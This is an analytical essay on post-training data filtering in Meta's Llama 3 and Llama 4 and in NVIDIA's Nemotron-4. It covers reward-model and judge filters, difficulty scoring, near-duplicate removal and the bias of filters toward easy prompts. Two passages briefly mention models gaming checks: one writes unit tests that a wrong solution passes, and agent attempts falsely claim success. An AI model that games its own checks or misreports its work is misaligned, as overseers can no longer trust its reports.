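Whether the union is a good rule depends on how much a bad example hurts. Let a good example add one unit of benefit and a bad one do c units of damage. The 1,000 examples fall into four groups:

| Marked by | Examples | Good | Bad | Worth keeping if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 110 | 10 | c < 11 |
| Judge only | 280 | 210 | 70 | c < 3 |
| Reward model only | 130 | 90 | 40 | c < 2.25 |
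| Neither | 470 | 90 | 380 | c < 0.24 |

The union is the best of these rules when c, the harm from a bad example relative to the benefit from a good one, is between about 0.24 and 2.25. If c were 5, Meta should have required both marks, and if c were close to zero, it should have skipped the filter. This calculation is crude because the thousandth good example adds less than the first, but it shows that the best rule depends on c, which recall does not measure.

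Three things suggest that c was low for Meta. Lambert and colleagues found for Tülu 3 that adding SFT data kept helping on average. Rejection sampling had already removed the worst answers to many prompts, so the answers the filter marked as bad may often have been only mediocre. A strict filter can also remove hard prompts along with bad answers, as Meta found with its code data (see the next section).

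However, Meta reports no comparison between training on the union and training on an alternative, though it does report results for other data choices. It found that deleting lines repeated across web pages from the pretraining data also removed some high-quality text, but kept the step because evaluations showed "strong improvements". It also ran ablations to choose the share of long documents in the SFT mix, and settled on 0.1%.

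Comparing models trained with and without the quality filter would be more complicated at full scale. At each stage, Meta averaged the weights of models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings, so the released model may not correspond to any single filtered dataset. But Meta could have tested the filter by training the 8B model once on the union and once on a random sample of the same size.

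### Difficulty as a count of intentions

Meta wanted to prioritise examples that were "more complex for the model". It used two measures, both of which rely on a language model to read the text and estimate its complexity. Neither measures how often the model being trained gets the prompt right.

The first difficulty measure was Instag, Lu and colleagues' method of counting a user's intentions. Their prompt gives ChatGPT one instruction and asks for the main intentions, each with a short explanation. For "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy", the tags were food recommendation, quantity and health.

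ChatGPT produced over 100,000 distinct tags. Lu and colleagues dropped those that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Merging spelling variants left 7,157, and merging tags with similar meanings left 6,587. They then used 1,772 associations between tags that almost always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", to merge those tags.

Cleaning up redundant tags matters for difficulty scores, because otherwise a plain maths question can have one intention counted twice and score as harder than it is. Meta used Llama 3 70B as the tagger and describes no clean-up of its tags. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) adapted the same tagging prompt to measure diversity by which tags a dataset covers. Redundant tags distort that measure less directly than they distort a count of tags per request.

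Lu and colleagues tested whether training on conversations with more tags helps. From a pool of 306,044 examples they drew ten subsets of 6,000, averaging 6.7 to 16.6 tags per conversation, and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, generally rose with the number of tags. All ten models outscored those trained on random samples, which averaged about 4.5 tags per conversation.

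The random samples weren't a clean control, though, because they covered only 71.9% of the tags in the pool, while the ten subsets covered all of them. In a second experiment that held the average at 5.0 tags, wider coverage also raised the score, so some of the lead over random selection probably came from diversity. Lu and colleagues also found that the trend faded when the subsets differed only slightly in tag count, which they suggest is because ChatGPT misses some intentions and the clean-up removes others. An Instag count can separate simple data from complex data, but it doesn't reliably distinguish sets with similar counts.

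### Difficulty as a rating

For its second measure, Meta prompted Llama 3 to rate the difficulty of each dialogue on a three-point scale. It cited *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) for the method. That paper tried two kinds of rating.

The simple version, taken from earlier work, shows ChatGPT one question and asks it to rate the question's difficulty and complexity from 1 to 10, without giving reasons. The scores bunch together. For example, "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" got an 8, as did an elaborate rewrite asking for personal reminiscences and details about the species.

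Liu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 seed questions five times, adding constraints or reasoning steps to make it more complex each time. They then had ChatGPT rank and score all six versions together. The birthday wish now got a 1 and the elaborate rewrite a 6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these scores to rate any question on its own. They call this method Evol Complexity, and they made a similar scorer for answer quality.

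To compare the methods, they used each one to select 6,000 examples from two pools of public data, then fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each selection. The stronger pool had about 300,000 examples and the weaker one had 100,000. They used ChatGPT to rate only 50,000 examples from each pool because it was expensive. The figures are MT-Bench scores.

| How they picked the 6,000 examples | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
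|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Most Instag tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Highest difficulty, rated directly (50,000 examples) | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Highest Evol Complexity (50,000 examples) | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Highest Evol Complexity (whole pool) | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest quality, rated directly (50,000 examples) | 5.61 | 4.44 |

Rating difficulty or quality directly did worse than random selection in both pools. The smaller pool explains some of this, because even Evol Complexity did worse than random selection when it could choose from only 50,000 of the stronger examples, though it still beat the direct rating on the same 50,000. Liu and colleagues give one score per method and no spread across training runs, so differences of about 0.1 may be noise. The gap of 0.68 between direct difficulty ratings and random selection in the stronger pool is less likely to be noise.

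Meta's rating method sounds more like direct scoring. Meta describes a prompt and a three-point scale, with no rewritten versions to compare and no trained scorer. Llama 3 may well be a better judge than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the ChatGPT result may not carry over. But a three-point scale can only make bunching worse, and Meta doesn't publish the prompt or how many dialogues received each score.

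### Sorting by quality times difficulty

The last step removed near-duplicates. Meta used an older language model, RoBERTa, to turn each complete dialogue into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Meta grouped the embeddings into clusters and sorted the dialogues in each cluster by quality score × difficulty score. It then went down each sorted list and kept a dialogue only if its cosine similarity to the earlier ones was below a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

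Here is an invented cluster of five dialogues about interest on loans, with both scores from 1 to 3 and a threshold of 0.90.

| Dialogue | Quality × difficulty | Similarity to higher-ranked dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| A: compare two loans with different fees and compounding periods | 3 × 3 = 9 | none ranked higher |
| B: compare two loans with different compounding periods | 3 × 2 = 6 | A 0.94 |
| C: find the monthly payment on one loan | 2 × 2 = 4 | A 0.85, B 0.92 |
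| D: explain compound interest | 3 × 1 = 3 | A 0.70, B 0.72, C 0.88 |
| E: define compound interest | 2 × 1 = 2 | A 0.66, B 0.68, C 0.80, D 0.95 |

A is ranked first, so it is kept. B is removed because it is too similar to A. D is kept because its similarity to every example ranked above it is below 0.90, and E is removed because it is too similar to D.

Whether C is kept depends on what Meta means by comparing each dialogue with "the examples seen so far in the cluster". If that means the examples kept so far, C is compared only with A, at a similarity of 0.85, and is kept. If it also includes dropped examples, C is too similar to B and is dropped, even though B is no longer there to represent it. The first reading is more likely, because Liu and colleagues compare each candidate only with the examples already selected.

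The order in which examples are considered also matters. Meta also cites SemDeDup, a 2023 method that, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), clusters the embeddings and keeps only the example nearest the cluster's centre from each group of duplicates. If A, B and C counted as one group, SemDeDup would keep C, which is closest to the average of the five, and drop A, the hardest question with a top-rated answer. Sorting by score before removing duplicates avoids losing A in this way.

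Meta ranks dialogues by quality times difficulty, but it doesn't explain how it combined its two quality signals into one score or its two difficulty signals into another. Raw reward-model scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a higher difficulty ranks the harder dialogue lower. If the difficulty scale starts at 0 instead of 1, every dialogue with the lowest difficulty gets a product of 0, whatever its quality. If Meta used tag counts for difficulty, which can exceed 15, they could outweigh a quality score that only goes up to 3.

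If quality were the judge's rating, most of the dialogues that passed the union filter would have the maximum (400 of 530 in the earlier invented example), so difficulty would decide most of the order. The dialogues competing for a place are near-duplicates, so their tag counts and ratings are likely to be close, and Lu and colleagues found the tag count least informative in such cases.

Difficulty scores also had a limited effect on which dialogues stayed in the data. In the procedure Meta describes, it removes an easy dialogue only if a similar one ranks higher. Any broader shift towards hard prompts must have come from the adjustments to the mix, for which Meta gives no figures.

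### How near is a near-duplicate?

Meta also doesn't report the threshold or the share of data that this step removed, which can be large. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) ran SemDeDup on manufacturing texts with a distance threshold of 0.15 (a similarity of 0.85). Together with an earlier pass that removed nearly identical texts, this deleted about 80% of the documents. That was pretraining data, which tends to contain different kinds of repetition than dialogues do, but it shows how much can depend on the threshold.

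The right similarity threshold depends on the embedding. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared 128,408 pairs of training and test problems and found that the chance of a true duplicate rose almost steadily with cosine similarity, with a practical cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6. Liu and colleagues used 0.9, and also tried thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9 with two kinds of embedding. With embeddings from LLaMA 13B, the model they were about to fine-tune, selection beat the baseline across that range. With a dedicated sentence-embedding model, performance dropped sharply as the threshold changed. They didn't test RoBERTa, so it's unclear which of the two it would resemble.

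Long dialogues are also harder to embed, because encoders can usually process only a limited amount of text at once. Meta's SFT examples averaged 846 tokens, and its long-context examples about 38,000. *ManufactuBERT* split long documents into 512-token chunks and averaged their embeddings, which can blur together the different subjects in a dialogue. Meta doesn't explain how it fitted whole dialogues into RoBERTa.

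Clustering reduces the number of comparisons needed to find near-duplicates. Comparing a million dialogues with each other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while comparing them only within 1,000 equal clusters takes about 500 million. However, near-duplicates that fall in different clusters are both kept.

The evidence that removing near-duplicates helps comes from outside Meta. Liu and colleagues first narrowed each of two pools to examples with similar products of quality and complexity scores, so that the selections would differ mainly in diversity. In the stronger pool, a model trained on 6,000 examples chosen with the similarity filter scored 6.17 on MT-Bench, against 5.82 with random selection. In the weaker pool, the scores were 4.68 and 4.34.

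Liu and colleagues also tested the full recipe that Meta's resembles, sorting by quality × complexity and then filtering by similarity. A model trained on 6,000 examples chosen this way from the stronger pool scored 6.46, against 5.84 for random selection. Four researchers compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the recipe's model on 34%, the model trained on randomly selected data on 23%, and neither on the rest. The paper doesn't compare the product with other ways of combining the two scores.

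The comparison with Meta is limited because Liu and colleagues sorted the entire pool and kept only 6,000 of about 300,000 examples, so a low score was enough to exclude an example. Meta sorted within clusters and set no such budget, so it used the same product only to choose which of several similar dialogues to keep.

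## Llama 3 code data and Llama 4: quality filters, hard prompts and easy prompts

Meta describes how a quality filter changed the model's benchmark scores only for Llama 3's code data, where the first version of the filter lowered them.

### A code filter that removed hard prompts

Some of the code answers Meta selected by rejection sampling contained bugs. Meta could not check every answer by running it, because the answers mix code with prose, and some prompts ask for pseudo-code or a change to a few lines of a larger program, neither of which can run on its own. Meta therefore had earlier versions of Llama 3 score each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and kept only the answers with a total of 2.

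Scores on downstream benchmarks then fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of examples with challenging prompts, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta revised the answers in some of the coding data it had categorised as most challenging until they met the judge's criteria. It says this led to "optimal downstream performance".

Meta doesn't name the benchmarks or give the size of the drop, the share of examples removed or the scores after the repair. It's also unclear whether people or a model revised the answers, and whether the repaired data beat the unfiltered data or only matched it. Still, this is better evidence than the company offers for its other filters, because Meta trained on the filtered data, saw a worse result and revised the data in response.

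The code filter's criteria, correctness and style, also differ from those in Meta's description of its general pruning, where the judge rated code on bugs and the user's intention. Checking for correctness is close to checking for bugs, but style and intention are different, since a program with clumsy variable names can do exactly what the user asked. Meta doesn't explain whether it ran two filters or described one filter in two ways. This matters because in the general pruning, an example that failed the judge could still be kept for its reward-model score, while in the code filter only the judge's scores counted.

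### How a quality filter changes the difficulty mix

A filter that doesn't measure difficulty can still remove a larger share of hard prompts than easy ones. In an invented example, each coding prompt has one answer. On easy prompts, 90% of answers pass on correctness and 90% on style. On hard prompts, 50% pass on correctness and 60% on style. If the two marks are independent, 81% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard ones pass both and score 2.

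| Data (invented numbers) | Easy | Hard | Total | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Correctness required | 720 | 100 | 820 | 12% |
| Correctness and style required | 648 | 60 | 708 | 8% |
| After revising 102 rejected hard answers | 648 | 162 | 810 | 20% |

The filter removes 19% of the easy examples and 70% of the hard ones. In general, if n_h and n_e are the numbers of hard and easy examples, and q_h and q_e the shares of each that pass, then

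hard-to-easy ratio after filtering = (n_h / n_e) × (q_h / q_e).

Here the ratio falls from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 11. Only the ratio of q_h to q_e affects the mix, so a filter that rejected 90% of both groups would leave it unchanged. Each extra criterion that answers to hard prompts fail more often shifts the mix further toward easy prompts, as the style mark does in the example.

Models get hard problems wrong more often, so even a perfect judge would reject a larger share of the answers to them, shifting the data toward easier prompts. A judge biased against long or unusual programs would make the shift larger.

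Revising the failed answers brings back problems that the filter had removed. Meta could have restored the balance with less work by giving each surviving hard example more weight (2.7 in the invented case), but the model would then train repeatedly on the same 60 hard problems, which are probably the easiest of the hard ones.

Meta revised answers until the judge passed them, which gave bad answers repeated chances to get through. If the judge wrongly passes a bad answer one time in ten, and its mistakes are independent, an answer that is still wrong after each of five revisions has a 41% chance of passing at least once. Revised answers could therefore contain more hidden bugs than answers that passed the first time, and those bugs would be concentrated in answers to the hardest prompts.

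Filtering also shrank the data, which could have caused part of the drop in scores. Meta doesn't report training on a random sample of the same size, or on the filtered set reweighted to match the original mix of difficulty.

### Code that a computer can run

Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for SFT and checked the code in about a million of them by running it. It did this because training the 405B model on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse, although the 8B and 70B models improved a lot when trained on a larger model's answers. Running the code gave the 405B model information that it couldn't get from its own outputs alone.

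Meta prompted Llama 3 to write programming problems based on random code snippets and then to solve them. A parser and a linter (a program that finds errors in code without running it) checked the solutions for syntax errors, uninitialised variables and similar faults. Llama 3 then generated unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as expected), which Meta ran in an isolated container. When a solution failed, Meta prompted the model with the error messages to revise it. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the data.

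About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. A filter without retries would have discarded these, and presumably many of them were for harder problems, so the retries limited the selection toward easier problems from the start. But the model could change its unit tests as well as its code. If it misread the problem, it could write a wrong solution and tests that the solution passed. Meta says these checks only approximated correctness.

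Unit tests are less useful for checking code explanations and documentation. For about 1.2 million dialogues, many of them of this kind, Meta used back-translation instead. For example, Llama 3 explained an existing piece of code and tried to reconstruct the code from the explanation alone. Llama 3 then scored how faithful the reconstruction was to the original, and Meta kept the highest-scoring examples.

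The round-trip check catches explanations that are wrong or leave out something important, but it doesn't measure whether they help a reader. An explanation that paraphrases every line would score very well and still be tedious for an expert and confusing for a beginner. Meta doesn't report the filter's cutoff or a run without it.

Meta also translated code from common programming languages into rarer ones, such as Python into PHP, and checked the results by parsing, compiling and running them. It reports a significant improvement for the rarer languages on MultiPL-E, a multi-language coding benchmark, but gives no figures in the text. The result supports adding the translated data but doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

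### Right answers with wrong steps

For maths, Llama 3 wrote several solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those with the correct final answer. This check can pass a solution that is right by accident, such as one that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. Meta also prompted Llama 3 to verify whether each solution was valid.

To catch such cases, Meta trained two kinds of reward model and used both to remove solutions with wrong intermediate steps. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a stepwise reward model scores each step, so it can in principle reject the crossed-out sixes. When a solution mixed text with Python, Meta also ran the code and dropped the solution if the result showed that its reasoning was invalid.

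These filters carry the same risk as the code filter. If the model writes ten solutions per problem, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields nine correct solutions on average, and a problem it solves 10% of the time yields one. About a third of problems with a 10% success rate yield none. Meta sampled a variable number of solutions per problem, which could offset this, but it doesn't explain how it set the number.

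For more challenging problems, Meta used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution step by step, trying several next steps and spending more effort on the branches that the stepwise reward model scores highly. This also helps keep hard problems that a filter might otherwise remove. Meta reports no comparisons that test the answer check, the reward models or the search. It assumes that wrong reasoning in the training data does harm, and Olmo 3 later examined that question directly.

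### Other languages, facts and tools

For prompts in languages other than English, Meta checked that each answer matched the prompt's language and script before a reward model ranked the answers. For example, a Hindi prompt typed in Latin letters shouldn't get an answer in Devanagari, even a good one. Without the earlier check, the reward model might rank an answer in the wrong script highest.

When answers to a factual question scored low, Meta changed the training answer instead of deleting the example. It took a passage from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a question about it and sampled several answers. Llama 3 then judged whether each answer was informative and whether it was correct according to the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to refuse the question. This score resembles a pass rate because it depends on what the model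 gets right, and Meta used it to identify the limits of the model's knowledge.

Meta doesn't explain why rejection sampling brought no gains for tool use. The human feedback may already have been so fine-grained that ranking more samples with a reward model added little. At each step of a dialogue, such as a search call or the answer based on its results, annotators compared two candidate messages and could edit one when both had major problems.

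Meta filtered the synthetic data for single tool calls, removing about 30% of it because the calls couldn't run or had other formatting problems. This is one of the few discard rates Meta gives for Llama 3's post-training data, but it doesn't report the result of training on the removed data.

### Llama 4: removing the easy half

By April 2025, Meta was filtering post-training data directly by difficulty. Meta's blog post *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, that was still training. It describes a new order for post-training, with light SFT first, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO.

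Meta explains that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much. A model that has learned to imitate one style of answer explores less during reinforcement learning and ends up less accurate, especially in reasoning, coding and maths. For Maverick, Meta therefore used Llama models to judge difficulty, removed "more than 50% of our data tagged as easy", and ran SFT on the harder remainder.

That phrase could mean that Meta removed over half of all its SFT data, or only over half of the easy part. Meta also says it pruned 95% of the SFT data for Behemoth, compared with 50% for smaller models, which favours the first reading. Meta doesn't say what criterion it used for the 95%, but an easy-or-hard tag alone probably wasn't enough. In the invented pool of 800 easy and 200 hard prompts, removing 500 easy ones raises the hard share from 20% to 40%. Keeping only 5% leaves 50 examples, so at least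 150 hard prompts must be removed too, and Meta would need another criterion to choose between them.

Meta gives no scores for a model trained on the full SFT set or on a random half of it. If the problem was that SFT constrained the model too much, removing a random half might have worked just as well as using the judge's tags to choose what to remove.

Llama 4's difficulty tags may be unreliable, since direct difficulty ratings did worse than random selection in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But Llama 4's judges were newer than those in Liu's experiments, and they had an easier task, because discarding the easiest half of a pool takes less precision than finding the best 2% of it.

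Meta reports that Llama 3's code filter hurt performance by accidentally removing hard prompts, and that deliberately removing easy prompts helped Llama 4. Both results favor hard prompts, but the Llama 3 evidence is only about code, and Meta does not quantify the effect in either case.

### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Meta chose harder prompts and credits this with a "step change in performance". For Maverick, it alternated between training the model and using it to filter prompts, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it used pass@k, usually defined as the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and ordered the prompts by increasing difficulty. During training, it also dropped prompts with zero advantage.

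Advantage is how much better an answer did than expected. A common way to estimate it is to sample K answers to the same prompt and subtract their average reward from each answer's reward. If all K answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. With independent attempts and a pass rate of p, the chance of this is

p^K + (1 − p)^K.

For K = 8:

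| Pass rate | Chance that all eight answers get the same reward |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 95% | 66% |

Difficulty filtering has a clearer justification here than in SFT, where an easy example still adds to the loss. This form of reinforcement learning mostly wastes computing time on prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, so choosing the hardest prompts available would also be a mistake.

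The model's pass rates change as it trains, so a difficulty score from the start of the run goes out of date. Maverick's repeated filtering deals with this, at least for prompts that become too easy. Meta doesn't say whether a prompt dropped as unsolvable could return once the model was able to solve it.

Meta presents all these choices as beneficial but reports no training run that leaves any of them out. Maverick's benchmark scores can't show whether the choices helped, because Meta also changed the architecture and used Behemoth as a teacher during pretraining. The best-known score in the announcement is 1417 on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, but that score is for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick.

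*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later paper with almost the same title, is an independent synthesis of public material, not the missing technical report, so it isn't a separate source on what Meta did.

### What Meta documented later

Meta gave much more detail in *CWM* (2025), its report on a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for code. One of the model's training tasks was fixing real software issues, with hidden tests to check each fix. Meta estimated the difficulty of each issue by having the SFT version of the model attempt it at least 32 times. It removed issues with a pass rate above 95%, so an issue attempted exactly 32 times was removed if the model failed at most once.

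Meta put issues with a pass rate of zero in a separate set and sampled them less often at the start of training. It added the hidden test to these prompts as a hint, which raised the pass rate from 0% to about 30%. A model that solves an issue 5% of the time will still fail 32 attempts in a row 19% of the time, but Meta kept these issues, so misjudging one did little harm. However, fixing a bug with the test in view is easier than fixing it from a description.

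CWM's developers also skipped answers with zero advantage. They explain that the number of answers contributing to an update would otherwise vary from batch to batch, making training noisier.

They improved their SFT data in a loop. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, sampled solutions from it, and selected the good ones with hand-written rules, such as preferring long attempts that passed all hidden tests with no tool errors. They then trained the original model on these solutions and repeated the process. Over these rounds, the SFT model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 30% to 37% and then to 43%. Without any such data, the model solved almost no issues because of formatting errors.

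That comparison tests the effect of adding the data but doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rules, and each round also had a better model writing the solutions. *CWM* credits the rules with reducing habits that reinforcement learning hadn't removed, such as editing mistakes, but gives no separate figure for this. The report's discussion of difficulty doesn't compare the 95% cutoff with any other cutoff or with no cutoff.

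Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open-weight model for agents, small enough to run on a home computer. The model learned partly from Muse Spark, a much larger Meta model whose weights were released in October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta collected Muse Spark's attempts at tasks from several points in its reinforcement learning and kept those with a reward above a threshold, favouring attempts from later in training, when Muse Spark was more capable.

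A single threshold for all tasks could again favour easy ones, since Muse Spark would earn high rewards on them more often. Favouring later attempts should reduce this bias, because by then the model could solve more of the hard tasks. Meta doesn't give the threshold or compare task difficulty before and after filtering.

For synthetic agent tasks, Meta removed failed attempts, and a model judge removed attempts that contained hallucinations or falsely claimed success. Within successful attempts, Meta gave the bad parts, such as faulty tool calls, a weight of 0. A long attempt at a hard task is more likely to contain a mistake, so this should keep hard examples that would be lost if a filter deleted every attempt with a mistake. Meta doesn't report how much data these steps removed or how a model trained without them performed.

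## Nemotron-4 340B: a five-attribute reward model as a filter

In 2024 NVIDIA released three Nemotron-4 340B models: a 340-billion-parameter base model, and an assistant and a reward model built from it. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), language models generated over 98% of the post-training data. People contributed about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half as ratings to train the reward model. NVIDIA used the reward model to filter the generated dialogues and preference pairs.

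### Ratings instead of comparisons

Meta's reward models learned from pairs of answers, so nothing in their training put scores for different prompts on a common scale. NVIDIA's reward model learned from ratings instead. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators gave each answer a whole number from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes.

| Attribute | What a 4 means | Annotator agreement (κ) | Mean rating | Correlation with helpfulness |
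|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Fully does what the user wanted | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1 |
| Correctness | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 0.793 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent throughout | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Uses the language of an expert | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | Particularly long or wordy | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

Cohen's κ is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The version used here weights a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

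NVIDIA built the reward model much as Meta did, but with five outputs, r₁ to r₅, instead of one. Training minimises their squared distance from the annotators' ratings, a₁ to a₅:

Σ_k ( r_k(x, y) − a_k )²

Unlike a pairwise loss, this loss rises if the model scores every answer to a prompt too high. Scoring an attribute five points too high adds 25 to it.

The scores therefore keep the meaning of the ratings, so a helpfulness score near 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the question. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) argue in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that such a model is best for filtering SFT data because a developer can set an absolute cutoff. The scores of their best pairwise model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on a set of benchmark answers, and a cutoff on that scale would mean little. The argument is good, but they don't report a filtering experiment to support it.

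### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

Over 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. Wang, Dong and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because they didn't expect the annotators to be able to judge them. They sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them. Each prompt got two answers from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models.

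At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The final dataset has 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, so NVIDIA relied on careful annotation rather than volume.

Annotators' agreement on helpfulness started at a κ of 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings for each answer. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which those three ratings still differed by more than 2 points. In total, they and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

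Some of this rise is automatic, because even the three closest of five random numbers will agree better than chance. The 0.791 therefore measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept, and two annotators rating a new answer would probably agree less. The reward model also learned mainly from answers that people could agree on, but NVIDIA applied it to every kind of dialogue.

About 29% of the prompts were multi-turn conversations. To avoid using ChatGPT's text, the team replaced its answers with new ones from a 22-billion-parameter model. For each turn, the team sampled 16 candidates, ranked them with three scorers and kept the one with the best average rank. Averaging ranks avoids the scaling problems that come from adding or multiplying raw scores, which might affect Meta's product of quality and difficulty.

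### Turning five ratings into one score

Filtering requires a single score, so NVIDIA takes a weighted sum of the five predictions. Wang, Dong and colleagues give three sets of weights. Two are for testing the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They used the third to compute a "goodness" score for choosing preference pairs in their own experiments.

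| Attribute | 340B reward model, RewardBench | 70B reward model, RewardBench | Goodness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0 |

The 0.30 is a guess at the intended value. The paper prints "0, 3" there, which looks like a misprint because it gives the list one entry too many.

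The choice of weights could change which dialogues pass the filter. Suppose an answer loses one point on both helpfulness and correctness but gains two on complexity. Under the 340B weights, it loses 1.04 and gains 0.94, so the added complexity almost makes up for the mistakes. Under the goodness score, it loses 1.45 and gains nothing for complexity. NVIDIA doesn't say which weights it used to filter the Nemotron-4 data.

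The 340B reward model picked the better answer in 92.0% of RewardBench tasks, averaged over four categories, the highest score at the time. It scored 95.8% on ordinary chat, 87.1% on "Chat-Hard" (telling a great answer from a good one), 91.5% on safety and 93.7% on maths and code. It scored only 67.4% on an optional fifth category, which is drawn from older preference datasets and left out of the overall score. NVIDIA attributes the lower score to not having trained on those datasets, as some competitors had.

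These figures are biased upward because the team searched for the best weights on RewardBench itself. The bias is probably small, since there are only five weights and nearly 3,000 tasks.

There is stronger evidence that HelpSteer2's ratings are good. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model separately on four datasets. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with Open Assistant (a crowdsourced dataset), 73.9% with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer.

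It's less clear that five attributes are better than one. NVIDIA claims that a multi-attribute model is better at separating real helpfulness from artefacts such as length. That is plausible, since a separate verbosity output can capture length. But when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a 70B reward model on helpfulness alone, it scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.4% with all five attributes. The best pairwise model they trained from scratch on the same prompts and answers scored 92.7%. These differences are small and could be noise, but they give no sign that the extra attributes helped.

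### Complex answers and difficult prompts

The "complexity" score measures the language of the answer, not the difficulty of the question. Under the annotation guidelines, an answer that a child could understand gets a 0, and one that reads like the work of a lawyer or doctor gets a 4. In one of the guidelines' examples, a list of eczema treatments full of drug names gets a 4, although the user's request was simple. A short "No" gets a 0, presumably even if it correctly answers a hard question in number theory.

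Wang, Dong and colleagues measured prompt difficulty separately. An older NVIDIA model, Nemotron-2 43B, rated each prompt from 1 to 5 by how many intentions and constraints it contained, an idea taken from Lu and colleagues' tag counts. The ratings were used to choose which prompts the annotators saw, with equal weight on levels 1 to 4 and double weight on level 5. The reward model doesn't predict this difficulty score.

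NVIDIA came closest to scoring difficulty in the Nemotron-4 pipeline when it compared synthetic prompts with real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, answered both sets, and the reward model gave the answers to the real prompts lower helpfulness scores on average. NVIDIA concluded that the real prompts were harder. The method resembles a pass rate, with a reward model in place of a checker. It doesn't separate difficult prompts from unclear ones, which also get unhelpful answers. NVIDIA presents the result as a description of its data and doesn't mention using it to select prompts.

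### From topics to filtered dialogues

Most of the SFT prompts were synthetic. Mixtral 8x7B generated topics and subtopics, which were combined with some that people had collected to make a list of 3,000. It then wrote questions and writing tasks on these topics and revised them to be more detailed. It generated maths and coding problems from 17,000 maths keywords and 12,000 Python keywords. NVIDIA also added prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, and real prompts from LMSYS. It removed LMSYS prompts flagged as unsafe from the SFT data.

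NVIDIA extended each prompt into a three-turn dialogue. An instruction-tuned model played both the assistant and the user, with descriptions of different user personalities to vary the questions. The reward model then scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA removed those below a "predetermined threshold".

NVIDIA doesn't give the threshold, the number of dialogues it removed, or how it scored a dialogue with three answers. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated only the last answer in a conversation, so scoring dialogues the same way would miss a mistake in the first answer. The final SFT blend had 200,000 examples, including several public datasets and the 10,000 examples from people, but NVIDIA doesn't give the size of the pool before filtering.

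### A fixed scale still favours easy prompts

Absolute scores make answers to different prompts comparable. But answers to hard prompts still tend to score lower, so a filter can remove too many of them, as Meta's code filter did.

In this invented example, answers to 800 easy prompts score 3.2 on average, and answers to 200 hard prompts score 2.4. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8.

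| Threshold | Easy kept | Hard kept | Hard share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 787 | 174 | 18% |
| 2.5 | 647 | 90 | 12% |
| 3.2 | 400 | 32 | 7% |

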